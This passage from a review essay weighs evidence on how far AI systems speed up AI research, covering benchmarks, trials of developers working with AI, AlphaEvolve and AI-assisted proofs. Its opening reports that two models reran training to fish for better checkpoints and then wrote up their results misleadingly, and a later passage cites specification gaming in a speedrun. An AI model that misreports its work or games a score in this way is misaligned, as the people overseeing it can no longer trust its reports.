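The models' own write-ups were much more positive. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained) but then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

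Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably learned about SDPO in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original paper's results, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. The models also struggled to make a recent, unfamiliar method work, a skill that benchmarks such as CORE-Bench do not test.

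InnovationEval so far covers only one invention, SDPO. It is a demanding test because Epoch AI chose a method that had succeeded, while many human ideas fail and never become papers. Nobody knows how often a human team would match SDPO with the same 3,000 GPU-hours, so it is hard to say how far the models lag behind human researchers.

Results are similar in training speedruns, in which contestants try to train a small model to a set standard as quickly as possible. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* distinguishes deep improvements from shallower ones and gives Muon as an example of a deep one. People developed Muon, and it cut training time in one speedrun by 21%. When Prime Intellect ran agents on a speedrun without internet access, the models differed a lot in how well they chose and interpreted experiments, but none produced a fundamentally new method. At least one model is a partial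 exception. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable brought new ideas to an image-recognition speedrun, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by adjusting the length of the training schedule.

Human experts rarely invent anything on a small budget either. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used an AI system to classify 540 solutions that models had submitted to eight research problems, as well as solutions from human experts. The system found no solution in either group with a component that was new to the literature. Of the human experts' solutions, 72% combined known components, 20% tuned a standard recipe and 8% changed the structure of a known component. A lack of inventions in a short test is therefore weak evidence that models are worse at inventing than people.

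### Answering an open question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on problems that had no score to improve. The problems were the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data is receiving a different kind of data from before. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and chips for experiments. The agent had to write a paper, and the researchers who wrote the original paper then graded it as if they were reviewing for a conference.

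The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, but not because of poor engineering. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck on errors. The authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

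The agents went wrong when tests didn't support those hypotheses. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, treated a failed test as final, and moved on to something narrower. In the tabular-data project, the agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours. It had 110 hours left, but instead of looking for a new approach, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, often for the same reasons that the human experts later gave. The agents added caveats in response, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

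GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way when Kirgis and colleagues gave it the tabular-data question, except that it used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

Two questions are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they already had their own answers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for thinking that imminent runaway self-improvement is unlikely. None of this seems enough to explain such low scores, particularly since both papers exceeded the page limit, which is grounds for rejection without review. The choice of models is a bigger concern, because Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5. The company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. If Epoch AI used the same limited version, that could explain part of Fable 5's poor result on InnovationEval.

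### Judging what to try next

The failures in both studies were partly failures of research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal to measure one part of research taste, the ability to design experiments and learn from the results. The model under test describes an experiment, and a separate agent (always Claude Opus 4.8) writes the code, runs it and reports back. This continues until the model has used 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip, or 120 hours have passed. TasteVal's eight problems include filtering training data and making models resist adversarial prompts.

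Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts used the same coding agent and had the same budget, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The baseline for each problem is the best human attempt. If that attempt needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needed 20 to reach the same score, the model has a compute multiplier of 2.

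Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about a thirtieth as much, $282 per attempt against $9,123. Opus 4.8, the model that wrote the two rejected papers, scored 0.84, which is statistically indistinguishable from the best experts' performance. Good experimental taste evidently does not guarantee good open-ended research, but a repeat of the Kirgis study with Opus 5.5 might well go better.

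The compute multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. Performance measured by the quality of the final solution, regardless of how much compute it took, did not accelerate in the same way and doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. The difference may arise because progress slows towards the end of an attempt. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on a tiny improvement, a model that starts out only slightly better can save most of those 20 hours.

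A higher multiplier would ease the compute bottleneck, because a company whose researchers learn twice as much from each experiment needs only half as many. Jaffe and Sherburn caution that they measured how much sooner one chip produces a result, while companies run many experiments in parallel at a much larger scale. The multipliers also vary enormously between problems, so the average of 2.3 could be quite different for another eight problems.

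The models still had one noticeable weakness, which was in checking whether an improvement was due to chance. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to find out. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that.

TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problem. A separate benchmark, *TASTE*, comes closer to testing that. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. They estimate that another researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

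A model guessing on 92 pairs would often score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. TASTE measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which project would have succeeded. One reader of the *TASTE* post objected that the judges lacked the resources to form a considered opinion.

Anthropic tested smaller decisions. From sessions in early 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, it picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It gave various models the session up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also shown how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The judge preferred the model's idea 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time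 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had done badly, so these percentages don't mean that Claude makes better decisions than they do. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Together, the figures imply that Mythos Preview would come out ahead overall only if researchers were doing badly at more than two-thirds of such moments. The improvement between models is more informative than the percentages themselves, although it relies on one Claude model judging another.

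### Why the results conflict

| Study | Budget | Feedback during the work | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Five agents for up to 48 hours | A score after each training run of about 30 minutes | Higher benchmark scores | Beat the best human idea on all seven failures |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | 40 hours on one chip | A score for each submission, usually within 10 minutes | Matching the best expert with less computing | 2.3 times as efficient |
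| Owen and Bye | 3,000 GPU-hours | Scores from full training runs | Matching a successful new method | 15% and 2% of its gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Six days and $3,000 | Comments from AI reviewers | A publishable answer to an open question | Two rejections |
| Baig and colleagues | One judgement per pair | None | Agreement with experts | 60%, against about 77% for people |

AI systems did best when they had a clear score, received it quickly and could improve it by combining known methods. An agent that makes 150 attempts can succeed even if most of them fail, as long as the good ones can be reliably identified by their scores. Without a score, the agent has to judge for itself which results are good, which the agents in the Kirgis study did badly.

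Jaffe and Sherburn tried to isolate the effect of scoring by telling the models, on four of their problems, that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Four problems are too few to rule out chance, and the experts in the baseline had been able to see their scores, but a loss of about half is plausible. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports a similar difficulty on 25 research challenges. Five models had 12 hours for each challenge and had to develop their own ways to measure success, and all five fell short of the target.

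InnovationEval shows that having a score to work towards is not enough. Sol and Fable 5 had a score and 75 times as much computing as a model gets for a TasteVal problem, but succeeding required more than known methods. It also matters which human work the AI systems are compared with. Epoch AI compared the models with one successful paper, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared them with the best of several experts. Chen and colleagues compared the best of many AI attempts with the work of people who had no chance to revise.

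What these results imply about the speed of AI progress depends on which kind of problem AI companies face more often. If most progress comes from many small improvements with measurable effects, as Anthropic argues, AI systems can already do much of the work. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research.

### Why these tests can understate a mixed team

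An agent working alone must complete every stage of a project, so one weak skill can make the whole project fail. Suppose a project has ten steps, and an agent succeeds 95% of the time at each of nine steps but only 10% of the time at the tenth, deciding when to abandon an idea. If the steps are independent, the agent completes about 6% of its projects. If a person takes over that decision and gets it right 70% of the time, the team completes about 44%. An agent that could do nine of the team's ten steps would therefore look almost useless if tested alone.

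The rejected papers fit this pattern. The agents had reasonable hypotheses and could build almost anything they needed, but they gave up on good ideas after weak tests. A supervisor who checked their work once a day could have told them to use a better dataset. Kirgis and colleagues deliberately gave no such advice, so their study does not show how much it would have helped.

Mixed teams can also benefit from AI systems that are wrong most of the time. Even when a researcher's next move was strong, the models in Anthropic's test suggested a better one about one time in five. A researcher who could recognise those better suggestions could use them and ignore the rest. For the price of one expert attempt at a TasteVal problem, a team could also run Opus 5.5 about thirty times and keep the best result.

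After reading the misleading write-ups in InnovationEval, Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check all of a model's research carefully, which reduces the value of delegating it. The 30 runs that started from human ideas showed that human guidance does not always help.

The test results also leave out some human work. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each TasteVal problem took about 30 hours to design and build, and Chen and colleagues had to choose and validate benchmarks before any agent could start. At a company, turning a vague goal into a problem with a reliable score is part of the research, and the "autonomous" agents' success depended on people having already done it. None of these studies compared experts with full use of AI to experts without it. That comparison requires trials of people using AI in their own work, and companies' records of how often the tasks they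 delegate succeed.

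## Experiments on people working with AI

Trials of people working with AI can compare the pair with a person alone and with the AI alone. Researchers call it augmentation if the pair does better than the person, and synergy if it also does better than the AI. Augmentation is enough for AI to speed up research. But without synergy, a company would get better results by giving each job to either a person or the AI, whichever does it better, and for a growing number of jobs that is the AI.

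Most early trials measured augmentation in programming, with encouraging results. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) summarises some of the main ones. In a laboratory experiment, programmers with an AI assistant finished a small JavaScript task 55.8% faster. In three field experiments with a total of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large firm, AI raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, and less experienced developers gained the most. However, we can learn little from a small exercise about work on a large codebase, and people can raise their task count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. METR designed a trial that avoided both problems.

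### METR's 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour to work on bugs and features they already wanted to work on.

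The developers listed their tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task, and AI was allowed for 136 tasks and forbidden for 110. When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time spent on corrections after a colleague's review. The developers had defined the tasks before the coin flip, so splitting up their work or writing longer code could not make AI look better.

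The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted larger savings, of 39% and 38%. The developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take long (the correlation was about 0.6), so their error was specifically about the effect of AI.

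Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five:

- The developers expected too much of AI, which presumably led them to use it where it did not help.
- They knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and it slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.
- The codebases were large and complex.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.
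- Its code was often not good enough. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

The trial was too small to test these causes separately, and it was also small for estimating its main result. A reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimated what repeated trials might find if their results varied as much as those of trials in medicine and economics. Plausible results ranged from tasks taking 55% less time with AI to 193% more, although a slowdown was more likely than a speed-up.

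Becker and colleagues warned that their result did not apply to programming in general or to future models. It is now out of date, because developers have since moved from the early-2025 tools in the study to agents that can work alone for hours. The study also found that people can use a tool for many hours and still misjudge whether it saves them time, and this finding is more likely to remain true.

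### Developers who refuse to work without AI

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, some of whom worked on smaller and less mature projects. METR (2026) reports these estimates:

| Trial and group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
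| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers, whom AI had previously slowed down, now worked about 1.2 times as fast with it. Both of the new intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than these estimates, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing from the trial. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also lowered the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

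A trial can miss a large speedup if developers withhold a few tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose somebody has one task like that and nine others that each take 2 hours without AI and 4% less with it. All ten would take 38 hours without AI and about 19 with it, so AI halves the total. If the developer withholds the 20-hour task, the trial measures only the 4% saving.

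Some of this had already happened in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back important or daunting tasks to avoid doing them without AI. METR believes that the problem affects only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but those developers and tasks may matter most for predicting how AI will affect research.

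Agents also made working time harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running and then struggled to say how long either job had taken. METR described the results as "only very weak evidence" for how much the speed-up had grown. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further, stating that the new data suggest recent models cause "material acceleration". That is probably true, but the evidence relies heavily on developers' own reports.

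### Trials on research tasks

As one remedy, METR considered returning to fixed tasks, which participants cannot withhold. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised trial of this kind, in which people tried to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning and social science papers with or without an AI agent. They were about twice as fast with the agent. The true difference is probably larger, because a fifth of the attempts without AI were unfinished at the three-hour limit, while every attempt with AI finished in time.

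The five people who did the work also wrote the study, so they knew what it was testing. The result is good evidence of augmentation on a practical part of research, but not of synergy. On the related CORE-Bench v1.1 benchmark, the best agent got every task right without human help, so the people in the trial may not have added much.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly gave each participant one of two AI models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

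This design measures how much AI's help improves from one model to another, but not how much faster people work with AI than without it. The improvement between models matters for acceleration because a constant labour uplift gives only a temporary burst of progress. However, the figure of 1.8 is not a reliable guide to research in general, because the pilot used a single task with a clear score, which is the kind of problem that agents handle best on their own. If Fable 5 working alone would also have been 1.8 times as fast as Opus 4.6 working alone, the whole gain came from the model.

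### Knowing when to defer

Fewer trials have tested for synergy, since they also need to measure how well the AI does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

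The losses were in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, combinations did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.19). That gain was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks let people contribute the idea while AI fills in routine detail. Writing an experiment's code is closer to a creation task, and choosing which of two projects to fund is a decision task.

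It mattered even more who was better at the task. Combinations gained when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46) and lost when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with one research team's experiments on recognising birds and spotting fake hotel reviews:

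| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

A rough calculation shows how much accuracy depends on when people defer to the AI. Suppose that people and the AI made mistakes independently, and that people kept their answer whenever the AI agreed. Then, when only one of the two was right, people chose the correct answer about 86% of the time for the birds, but only about 60% of the time for the hotel reviews. For the reviews, accepting the AI's answer every time would have raised their overall accuracy from 69% to 73%.

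In research, too, the outcome can depend on the person's expertise. *Position* (2026) describes a complexity theorist who used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write up a theorem. The model planned the paper and expanded the proofs, while the theorist pointed out missing context and corrected a false assumption in a lemma. A less expert user could have ended up with a misleading paper from the same process.

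Most AI systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative, but the results for generative AI have so far been similar. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects could be used for the second comparison, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed studies, which tend to test outdated models.

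Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it fits the explanation about deferral, because a sensible division of labour settles in advance whose judgement to use for each part. Programmers already work roughly this way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

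Novices' sessions met Anthropic's strictest standard of success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge of the subject. After an error or other setback, the success rate ranged from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. These figures don't come from an experiment. AI classifiers judged both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, so a successful session may have made the user look more expert.

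The two meta-analyses suggest that once AI is clearly better at some part of the work, a person who reviews and overrules it can make the result worse. They don't show that people are a hindrance in AI research. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their 2024 analysis leaves out tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone but can do with the other's help. Much of research may consist of such tasks, as the agents' rejected papers suggest.

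### When checking costs more than it saves

Deferring to the AI saves time only if people do not have to redo its work to trust it. Suppose a programmer spends three hours writing some code and one hour checking and fixing it. An agent cuts the writing to half an hour, but the code is unfamiliar and contains subtle mistakes, so checking and fixing it takes four hours. The task now takes 4.5 hours instead of four, even though the writing was six times as fast. If the agent wrote the code instantly, the task would still take four hours. If the code were good enough to check and fix in an hour and a half, the task would take two hours.

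The same idea gives a simple break-even rule. If a task takes T hours by hand, prompting and checking the AI take c hours, and the AI's work is usable with probability q, then the expected time with AI is

c + (1 − q) × T

and AI saves time when c is less than q × T. For a one-hour task with half an hour of prompting and checking, a 40% chance of success gives an expected 66 minutes, and an 80% chance gives 42. A moderate improvement in reliability can therefore turn a slowdown into a speed-up, which may be part of what happened between METR's two trials.

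At a company, a colleague often checks the code an engineer writes with AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied about 700 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, comparing those that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. But reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions. The number of finished work items barely rose, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

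This was not a randomised trial, and not all of the firms' engineers used the agents. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that found a similar pattern with larger gains. In that study, AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects by 50% and releases by only 30%. Code output is therefore a poor measure of what AI adds, at AI companies and elsewhere, unless checking also speeds up.

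### From single tasks to a research programme

Even a perfect trial of single tasks could greatly overestimate or underestimate how much AI speeds up a whole research programme. It could miss gains from running agents in parallel. Suppose a task takes a person two hours by hand, while an agent takes three hours, including 45 minutes of the person's attention. The agent is slower on a single task, but the person can supervise four such tasks at once and finish them all in three hours instead of eight.

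A fixed list of tasks also misses changes in what people choose to do. METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in the value of the work, and notes that the three can differ substantially. For example, if an agent lets a researcher make charts in one hour that would have taken 20, the task speed-up is 20. But if the researcher would never have spent 20 hours on those charts, they are worth less than 20 hours of work. A trial that uses only old tasks can also understate the gain in value, because it leaves out valuable experiments that people used to consider too laborious.

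Trials usually provide the problem and the computing power it needs, so they leave out the compute bottleneck and the risk of working on the wrong problem. They also leave out how one experiment's result affects the next experiment. Getting an answer on Monday instead of Friday can save a week of work on a bad idea, but a trial that ends when the task is finished does not measure that benefit.

Researchers also have to agree on what their results mean. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) cites an experiment at Procter & Gamble in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on innovation tasks, which suggests that AI can replace some of what colleagues contribute. But the paper also proposes that evaluating results together can become the bottleneck when team members each work with AI in private sessions. Five researchers could each work twice as fast and still take just as long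 to decide which of their results to build on.

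## Discoveries made jointly by people and AI

Most trials end when the participant finishes the task, whereas reports of real discoveries also cover what happens afterwards, up to the use of the result in a training run or a chip. To compare these discoveries, we need to know who posed the problem, who had the key idea, who checked the result, and whether the result made AI development faster.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is one of the best-documented cases of joint discovery. It uses language models to improve computer programs, and Google has applied it to the software and chips used to train those models.

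### How AlphaEvolve works

People define the problem. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that the user provides a working program, with markers around the parts that the system may change, and a scoring function that runs any new version and returns one or more numbers. The first program can be crude. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It proposes a change. The system picks an earlier program from its database, adds a few others as inspiration, and shows them to a language model with their scores. The model suggests edits to the code.
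2. It runs the new program, usually on small, cheap tests first, so that broken versions drop out early.
3. It scores the program with the user's function.
4. It selects what to build on. Programs with high scores become starting points for later rounds, but the system also keeps some that work differently, so that it does not get stuck on variations of one idea.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, where the language model produces the mutations and the scoring function determines each program's fitness. When Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time, instead of letting it build on earlier attempts, results got worse on both of the problems they tested.

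The loop needs an automatic score because a search can involve thousands of programs. If an engineer took ten minutes to judge each of 5,000 programs, the judging would take about 20 working weeks. The score also limits the effect of the model's mistakes, since a bad suggestion gets a low score and goes no further. Google Cloud's user guidance, *Evaluator implementation patterns*, recommends computing the score with ordinary code instead of asking a language model for it, and giving partial credit so that a program that passes some tests ranks above one that passes none. Novikov and colleagues consider the need for an automatic score the system's main limitation, because it rules out problems that require experiments by hand.

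Writing the scoring function can also take a lot of human work. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), researchers set up most of the mathematical experiments within hours. But the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Both accounts can be true, because researchers may write a first scoring function in an afternoon and then discover from the results which requirements they left out.

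### Google's data centres and training code

Novikov and colleagues describe four uses of AlphaEvolve on Google's infrastructure. Two involve kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on a chip.

| Problem | What people provided | What AlphaEvolve found | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | A simulator with past workloads | A short formula for ranking machines | Newer workloads, then measurements after deployment | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity |
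| A matrix-multiplication kernel for training Gemini | Run time on real chips as the score | A better rule for splitting up large multiplications | Matrix shapes kept out of the search | Kernel 23% faster, training time 1% lower |
| An attention kernel for running a model | The existing code as a reference | Edits to code that a compiler had generated | Random inputs, then human experts | Kernel 32% faster |
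| A circuit in Google's AI chip, the TPU | Targets for area and power | A rewrite that removes unnecessary bits | Google's chip designers | Part of an upcoming chip |

In the data-centre case, engineers had already turned scheduling into a packing problem. A machine that runs out of memory cannot take another job even if its processors are idle, so that capacity goes to waste. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job needs, and m the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's formula is

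score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to the least when c equals m, so the formula favours machines on which the job uses both resources evenly. A machine where the job needs 20% of each scores −2.4, while one where it needs 10% of the processors and 40% of the memory scores −4.75. Google preferred this solution to one from deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and engineers could read and debug it.

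The kernel case shows that a large task speed-up can bring only a small acceleration. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve reduced several months of engineering to days, although Google DeepMind put the original time at weeks in its announcement. Either would be a large speed-up, but the 23% faster kernel cut training time by only 1%. Even a kernel that took no time to run would have cut it by only about 5%, by Amdahl's law.

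If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume, Google would need a discovery of this size about every two days to keep up. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say they take months to feed back into the next version of AlphaEvolve. The TPU circuit contributed even less, because ordinary chip-design software independently found the same improvement at a later stage.

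Google has since used AlphaEvolve more widely, and it is now a regular tool in TPU design, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026). In two days it found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models and improve the model's quality. This speedup is far larger than Gemini's 1%, probably because Klarna's training code had more room for improvement.

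### Chips and kernels at other companies

OpenAI's models have also improved chip designs. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes how the models rewrote the code that describes the circuits of Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom chip for running AI models, and of AMD processors. According to *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, one new multiplier design for Jalapeño took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that the models' changes reduced circuit area by about 13% in the chip's vector unit and 10% in its matrix unit. Tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements.

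The AMD work is stronger evidence, because AMD is a separate company that had already optimised the designs and had to decide whether to use the changes. It put some of them into chip designs that it recently sent for manufacture. Measures of power, performance and area improved by up to 14% in parts of its flagship GPU and by less than 10% in parts of its next flagship CPU. *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) applies the 14% to the whole GPU design, but that figure is the best result for individual parts.

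OpenAI says less than five months of this work achieved what usually takes about a year, which would be a task speed-up of roughly 2.4 or more. The benefit to AI research will be smaller and come later. If the improved parts fill a third of a chip and each shrinks by 10%, the whole chip shrinks by about 3%. AMD also still has to manufacture the chip. Both companies have a commercial interest in the work appearing successful, since AMD has agreed to supply OpenAI with six gigawatts of GPUs. The case still matters for the growth models, because many of them assume that AI speeds up software progress but not hardware progress.

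Google uses AI to write kernels, and Import AI reports that Meta does too, using language models to write optimised ones for its own infrastructure. The newsletter points out that kernels suit AI unusually well because the results are easy to verify.

*Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes in unusual detail how people and agents divided the work on an entry in a kernel-writing contest. People set the goal (the lowest average delay), the constraints and the rules for accepting a change, and built the testing tools. The agents searched for faster code. When the agents stopped making progress, people switched between GPT and Claude models, moved the search to a different part of the implementation, or had several agents debate. So people judged when an approach had stopped producing improvements, the judgement that agents got wrong in the study by Kirgis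 and colleagues.

Some discoveries sound relevant to AI but do little to advance it. Training a model is largely matrix multiplication, and AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications instead of 49, the first improvement of its kind in 56 years. Davis (2025) objects in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that for matrices of real numbers the method would need between 50 and 144 real multiplications, so it is unlikely to save time in practice.

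In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), researchers had AlphaEvolve rewrite their program for estimating how the number of operations needed to multiply very large matrices grows with their size. Each version ran for about five hours on one GPU, and the researchers confirmed the final result in exact arithmetic. However, Davis describes the theoretically fastest matrix multiplication algorithms as "completely impractical".

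### Two mathematical proofs

Results in pure mathematics are useful here because mathematicians sometimes describe in detail how they and an AI system arrived at an idea. The results themselves rarely speed up AI development.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. By his own account, Alpöge was trying to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the right counterpart in the full problem. From there Claude "far outpaced" him and supplied many of the decisive steps. For example, one part of the argument links a long chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. It is unclear from his account whether Claude could have found the direction alone.

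Computers checked the Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can verify every step, without an ordinary paper (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). A group of independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also ran four checks, one of them with a separately written proof checker, and found no errors.

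People are taking longer to understand the proof. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to it with the help of three AI systems, and the 22 November draft still relied on thirteen statements that lacked a full written proof. If AI research produced results like this, a company could use them immediately, but its researchers might struggle to build on them.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI". This is plausible for kernels and circuits, but less clear for choosing research directions, because small training experiments don't give definite answers as a proof checker does. Their results are noisy and may not hold for larger models.

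The other case is the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. OpenAI published a solution in September 2026. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger result. By then, people were already arguing over who deserved credit for the first one. In Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

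A proof checker cannot settle this dispute, because it verifies the steps of a proof, not their origin. An idea can reach a model through a prompt, its training data or a colleague who has heard a rumour, or the model can find it independently. To trace the idea, an outsider would need private records from the companies and the mathematicians. The same uncertainty makes it hard to say how much of a company's progress comes from AI.

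### Missing failures

These cases show that people and AI systems can make useful discoveries together, but not how often they succeed. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and improved on it on about 20%. Davis complained in June 2025 that DeepMind had published the statements of the 13 problems with improved solutions, but not those of the other 37 or more. DeepMind had also not reported how many attempts the results took, or how much human time and computing power.

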